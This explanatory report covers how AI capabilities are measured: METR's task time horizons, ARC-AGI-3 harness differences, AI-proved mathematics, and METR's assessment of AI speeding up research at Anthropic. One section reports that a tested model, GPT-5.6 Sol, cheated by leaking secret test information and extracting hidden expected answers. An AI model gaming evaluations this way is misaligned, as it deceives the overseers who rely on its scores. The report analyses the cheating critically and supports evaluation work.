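### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR released a revised chart with a new task suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, along with other evidence about whether models can speed up AI research. Their title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that TH2 adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old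 ones, and some that are more open-ended.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures and attributes them to the technology publication The Information. Models still did worse than people on tasks that called for judgement.

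Doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. That pace falls between TH1.1's doubling times of 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024 and 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, so it doesn't show a clear change of pace. The slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* is not yet obvious. The figure of "about a working week" is also less certain than it sounds, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 and estimated the rest. Week-long tasks are even harder to time, since that requires finding qualified people willing to spend a full week on a test, several times over.

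### How cheating changes the result

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026, it found a problem that longer tasks alone won't solve. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it defines as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

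A tester can score a cheating run as a failure, score it as a success or leave it out, and the same set of runs then produces three different horizons. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester drops those runs. With a *β* of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 6, 27 and 14 hours. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not METR's results for Sol.)

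Counting a run as a failure when the model cheats makes sense to someone who wants to know what the model will deliver, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But this may understate the model's capability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Dropping those runs inflates the success rate if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Undetected cheating counts as success whichever rule is used.

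METR did not consider the figures robust. It also notes that the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't purely a property of the model. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Sol's result shows that propensity and capability can be hard to separate, even in a test designed to measure only capability. An agent that looks for weaknesses in the scoring may be very capable, but its score no longer indicates how much of the intended work it can do.

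### A separate series for cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks how long a cybersecurity task models can complete on their own. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that the newest models exceeded the earlier trend. The institute also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the more recent estimates for the 50% horizon.

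Because a different organisation ran different tasks, the result makes it less likely that the rapid growth is an accident of METR's suite, but it provides less evidence about work in general. A program can usually check whether an attack on a test system succeeded, so cybersecurity suits reinforcement learning for the same reason that programming does. The two series also cover similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counts only six tasks between two and four hours long and says most of them were cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model improved at nothing else. METR has since added 73 tasks, which makes the horizon harder to raise this way, but developers still have an incentive to try, since The Indian Express reports that AI companies compete for the highest horizon.

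### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Marcus considers this assumption flawed, and it does fail in some fields. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study with a similar finding across a broad range of economically relevant work. But on METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts AI success well overall.

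Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans take over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. To check that the curve was not merely fitting noise, they fitted it to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. It did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

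The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the corrected estimates are outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore show the steady rise in ability on this suite more reliably than the exact number of minutes each model has reached. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

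In another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each time as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts and ignores the people who failed. Carrying those uncertainties through to the final results made the confidence intervals on the horizons 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some people is longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

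Most of that stability follows from simple algebra. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, this shifts all the points by the same amount and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. The error affects the doubling time only if the factor varies with task length.

ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of that kind but could not test it with the public data. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. The post has not been peer reviewed, and ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all the code. Its main conclusion still fits the algebra, and it agrees with the comparison of TH1 and TH1.1 that a change in the mix of tasks is a bigger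 threat to the trend than timing errors that affect all tasks alike.

### Objections about realism, and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He thinks the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few, unrepresentative, and drawn from its own circle. The reanalysis of human times suggests that flaws in the sample would affect the estimated horizons much more than the doubling time, unless the resulting bias varies with task length.

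The complaint about realism is harder to answer with statistics. Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program must be able to score every result, which reduces the need for sensible value judgements. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake. Most of these features probably make the tests easier than a job of the same nominal length.

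Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the task's field can often finish much faster. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* says as much as ten times faster, and puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at only 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

Results can be much worse even on tests that a program scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary computer software, and two people estimated how long each would take a person. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, about 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. It didn't reach 50% even in the shortest group, while Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite. The two tests differ in scoring and in how they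 estimate human time, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large shows why a horizon needs to be stated with the kind of task it describes.

METR largely accepts the criticism of its tasks. It listed the differences from real work in its original paper, has since published notes on the measure's limits, and included more open-ended tasks in the November update. To address the shortage of long tasks, it more than doubled their number in TH1.1 and then added much longer ones in TH2. Both steps help, but estimated task lengths are a weak substitute for lengths measured by timing people. To get dependable lengths, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) used only 96 of the TH1.1 tasks, all from HCAST or RE-Bench and all with measured human times.

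There is also evidence that the measured horizons are too low for some kinds of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), or converted a large game to run on another system, projects that would take a person many weeks or months. The agents' work had flaws, but it was better than most people would have expected from their measured horizons. All of these projects had very precise specifications, so an agent could succeed at a month-long job of this kind well before it could be trusted with a vague one that takes an afternoon.

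### Extending the line to a month of work

The horizon would have to double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month, which is about 167 hours. That would take about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Months needed at 3.6 per doubling | Months needed at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
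| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |

If we count from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, AI would be able to finish month-long tasks around May 2027 at the faster rate and May 2028 at the slower one. At the faster rate, it would also reach week-long tasks in October 2026, which is roughly when the models in the November update reached them. This match is only weak support for the faster rate, because the two results come from different task suites and the 16-hour starting figure was only a lower bound.

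*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to these three lengths and to an eight-hour working day. It says its dates show what follows if the trend continues and are "not a forecast of product replacement". Its date ranges reflect the choice of models but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, so the true range is wider.

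The projected date for month-long tasks depends more on the assumption of a constant doubling time than on the starting horizon. ErnestScribbler considers it possible that the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. An error of that size would move the date by about four months with a 3.6-month doubling time and eight months with a seven-month one. Those two doubling times already give dates a year apart, and growth could also become slower than either implies.

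The extrapolation also assumes that the pattern among shorter tasks roughly predicts how much harder a month-long task is than a day-long one. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this should hold. TH1.1's tasks stop at about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could stay flat as tasks get longer, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case AI would complete month-long tasks sooner than the table shows. It could also rise steeply, perhaps because longer projects involve more decisions that nobody has specified in advance, and AI would then complete them later. TH2 adds evidence about longer tasks, but only of the kinds METR included.

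These dates are all for 50% success. For a model with the slope in the worked example, an 80% chance of finishing month-long tasks would come 2.3 doublings later, which is about eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. With the wider gap between 50% and 80% success that Opus 4.5 showed, the delay would be about 12 or 24 months. Even then, one in five projects would fail, and someone would have to check the work to find out which.

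## Tests of whether AI systems reason for themselves

A model's time horizon would be the same whether it finished long tasks by working them out or by piecing together solutions from its training data. Tests of whether a model reasons for itself could check at least three abilities: solving problems unlike those it was trained on, producing results that nobody had before, and choosing problems well and recognising good answers that no program can mark. Current systems do very well on unfamiliar puzzles and have produced remarkable new mathematics. There is less evidence on how well they choose problems and judge answers, and the results are weaker.

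### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a program can pick up a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows several pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every area the lines enclose is yellow. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format, but its tasks combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context.

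ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tried them on about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Players score higher by using fewer actions, so pressing every button until something works gets a low score.

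ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also published a 99.9% score for Astra using a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

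| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
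| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses run the same model but differ in what it remembers. Under the Standard harness, Astra keeps only what it has written down from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 34 points more in the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it. Most of Astra's difficulty therefore seems to have been in retaining what it had already worked out.

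The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is more relevant for judging what a customer's agent could do, since OpenAI designed its features for the model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% makes no sense because the two figures come from different harnesses, but the comparison circulated widely, and TNW admits to having printed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retained reasoning and condensed conversations tripled Sol's score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it holds up, an older model can also score close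 to 100% with enough help.

Astra's play is harder to explain as recall than a correct exam answer is. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze game, then added rules for combat and later for the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

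Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Because games can be scored automatically, a developer could also build thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. New games would then differ from the training games only in their details.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper Apple released in June 2025, seemed to show that reasoning models fail when problems merely get longer. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, and never places a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n*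 − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to write out every move.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

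One of the two main objections in Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that Apple marked models as failing for not solving unsolvable versions of a puzzle. The objection is correct. The puzzle asks the solver to ferry pairs of characters across a river under certain restrictions, and it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran out of space, is only partly right. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens (fragments of words) at roughly ten per move, far more than the 64,000 or so the models could write. Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, and the models supplied it. But models were already failing at around eight discs, which need only about 2,500 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025)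 repeated two of the puzzles and found that models still struggled at about eight discs, even when they could proceed in stages. They did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

Apple's finding still shows that these models couldn't carry out a long procedure without a mistake. The success rate can fall sharply as puzzles get longer, even if the model is nearly as good at each move as before. If a model gets 99% of moves right and its errors are independent, it will solve a three-disc puzzle 93% of the time and an eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time. Software around the model can compensate for these errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, gave the model the method, and chose each move by a vote among repeated samples. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.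 When Astra can run code, it tends to avoid the problem by writing a solver. Neither case shows that a model on its own could write out a thousand moves without error, but few people could do that either.

### Mathematics that nobody had proved

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, unless an old paper contains a solution that nobody noticed. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of its authors, Thomas Bloom, maintains the public catalogue of Erdős's problems and so is well placed to notice an old solution. Astra's success rate on the benchmark was 3%, or about two conjectures, although it solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. The low score partly reflects the budget, since $300 per conjecture doesn't buy many attempts at a problem that specialists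 have failed to solve.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in a release called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI says that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming the solutions could take some time. The collection also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. The Erdős benchmark is much smaller, but its problems and budget were fixed in advance.

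The unreleased model was behind OpenAI's September claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean. The effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, so it was very different from a $300 attempt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the result as widely considered credible but not yet formally recognised.

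The same article describes a dispute over credit. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, says OpenAI reached its answer using the approach that he and Levent Alpöge had been following. Critics accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Even a correct proof would not show how much of the idea came from the model.

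On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get, even for numbers far too big to check. Alpöge released the proof as Lean code without a conventional paper.

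Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last. Experts still have to check that the code states the right problem and adds no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. In this case, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had an independent formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

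On 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, certified the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's, and that separate programs then checked the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a wider version.

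Recognition will take longer, because the Clay institute's rules call for publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. As of early December, no journal had published a readable account, and the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result but noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which may make it easier to understand.

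By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards a promising setting, and Claude then supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, which went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. If that is accurate, Claude contributed an original idea of a high order. But Lean can't check who had which idea, and the account comes from an employee of a company whose shares had started trading the day before. (Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied a connection.)

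People also chose both of these famous problems. A smaller result from August is a partial exception. Anthropic had asked Claude to work on the Riemann Hypothesis, and Claude instead produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, the function the hypothesis describes. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product. Two of its mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

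### Choosing problems and judging results

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tests of how well models judge what research is worth doing and whether its results mean anything. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

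Designing an evaluation is a fair test of judgement, because a task can have clear instructions and a working scoring program and still measure nothing of interest. However, whether the evaluation counts as good depends on what one organisation's staff find useful. Grading philosophical arguments is less like ordinary research, but it also takes judgement to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good.

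In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects, giving them the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to convince when an answer differs from their own, though they also know best what would count as an answer.

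A third study tested AI systems' choices on a task where a program can measure the outcome. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but found many of them not very original.

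The models could get feedback on every idea by timing a training run. The hard part was deciding which ideas to try, which is also hard for people. Two leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### Why training favours tasks a program can mark

A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and one passes the tests, the average score is 1/8, so the successful attempt is 7/8 above average and the others are 1/8 below. Training then makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Developers therefore need many problems near the limit of what the model can do, and a way to score the attempts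 with little effort.

A choice between two research proposals is harder to check than an answer to a programming problem, which a good set of tests settles in one run. If an expert picks the better proposal 60% of the time, it would take about 65 independent opinions for the majority to be right with 95% probability. The developer could carry out both proposals and compare the outcomes, but that might take months, and luck would affect the result. A model trained on experts' opinions can also learn to write proposals that impress the experts without being any better.

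The record fits this explanation. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, observed that reasoning models had advanced most on complex problems with easily verified answers. The proof assistant Lean has since made research mathematics more like programming, because it can check proofs that no referee could get through. This may partly explain why models have gone from competition problems to famous conjectures but still fail to design a useful evaluation. It also suggests that developers can extend the progress to other fields by finding ways to check answers automatically.

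OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of real tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Programs can test much of that code, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well.

### Whether the gap is closing

Models are improving at judgement tasks. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful. The bar may have been set too low to indicate real usefulness, or a borderline evaluation may still not be worth an expert's time.

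Improvement on judgement tasks doesn't mean that the gap is narrowing, because models have also improved enormously at checkable tasks. Over roughly the same year, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13% to 100%. Expert ratings and percentage scores have no common unit, so the two improvements can't easily be compared. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month, but he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with real research tasks, which mix routine coding with judgement and so can't show how judgement alone is changing.

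Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Judgement is hard to both train and measure because qualified people have to assess the answers, and they often disagree.

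## Measurements inside AI companies of AI speeding up AI research

More capable agents could matter most in AI research, since each improvement might help to produce the next one, as Good suggested. The work includes decisions that a program can't check, so no outside test covers all of it. AI companies have better evidence, because they can compare how fast their models improve now with earlier years and count how often an agent finishes the work that their own staff give it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released such figures in the autumn of 2026, and at first sight the figures don't agree.

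### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time workers. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

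*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), a long commentary by Zvi, includes METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and data on headcount, amounts of code, spending on agents, training compute, and how efficiently the company used that compute. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. METR worked most closely with two employees who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. They gave METR expert help, but METR therefore depended on the company's own analysts to interpret the data.

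In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

What remains is a mixture of measurements, staff opinions and METR's own judgements.

| Finding | Basis |
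|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. | Measured, by fitting lines to models' scores |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. | Inferred from internal data; METR is confident of it |
| Staff think the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. | Self-reported in informal polls |
| Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to. | Judged from all the evidence; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
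| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. | Guessed, with substantial uncertainty |
| Nothing METR saw would block further progress in the next 12 months. | Judged; METR is not confident, and its view changed several times |

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. In the opening of its report, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research yields diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. The team still disagreed at the end, but most members had come to accept a doubling.

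### How the index measures a change of pace

The measured result comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch's statistical method but different tests. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the internal tests to Epoch's public data, so a model's AECI score isn't comparable with its public ECI score.

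To detect a change of pace, METR fitted one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart the recent line rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks matches the progress "between October 2023 and October 2025".

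The choice of break date matters a great deal when few models come after it. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, a break at Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.9. A break at Opus 4.6, released about two months later, gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The line after the later break covered only about two months and depended almost entirely on one very strong model. METR had several more models by October, which makes its estimate much steadier. Even so, Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

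Some of METR's most important data points are models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 had estimated a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to METR's explanation in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi says that the data with the internal models included don't fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with the same pace before and after it, though he thinks the public models alone could.

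The estimate also depends on whose models are in the data. When METR included all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so adding their scores could hide some real acceleration. The difference is important because a company that speeds up from behind might only be catching up, rather than moving the whole field as a company at the front would. Epoch's public index shows little sign of acceleration at the front, since its best score has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than before.

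### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in pace rather than 80% of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that extra 1, and without it the pace would be 1.2. By this arithmetic, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would otherwise be. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 for the new pace, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1. The true effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, because staff were already getting some help from models in the earlier period.

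METR ruled out one rival explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when Mythos Preview was new, suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute unusually sharply for that model, which would bring future gains forward without changing the long-run pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. METR later saw the internal figures and was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that compute could still have jumped if METR meant only that it was not doubling more often than before.

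To test how much the conclusion depends on the lines METR drew, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores well. The ratio is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it. The Opus models' scores alone have lately risen by 34.8 points a year. That can't continue for long, because they would soon overtake the Mythos models, and dprkay suspects that part of the rise comes from training Opus on Mythos's output. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one, but adds that with error bars this wide, all of this may be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

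Timing is the best argument against AI having caused most of the speedup. The faster line starts in October 2025, when agents were much less useful than they are now, and METR itself thinks that other causes played a large role at first. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that the main one may have been large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company began this training. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate also doubled. As far as the sparse public data show, each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its own speedup. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain a year later.

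This account explains why the public frontier hasn't sped up twice. It is also compatible with METR's finding on compute, since a company can move computing power into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. It explains the most recent models less well. The effect of a one-off change of method should eventually wear off, whereas help from ever better agents should keep making the line steeper. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen again lately, but outsiders can't see how strong that evidence is because of Anthropic's redactions.

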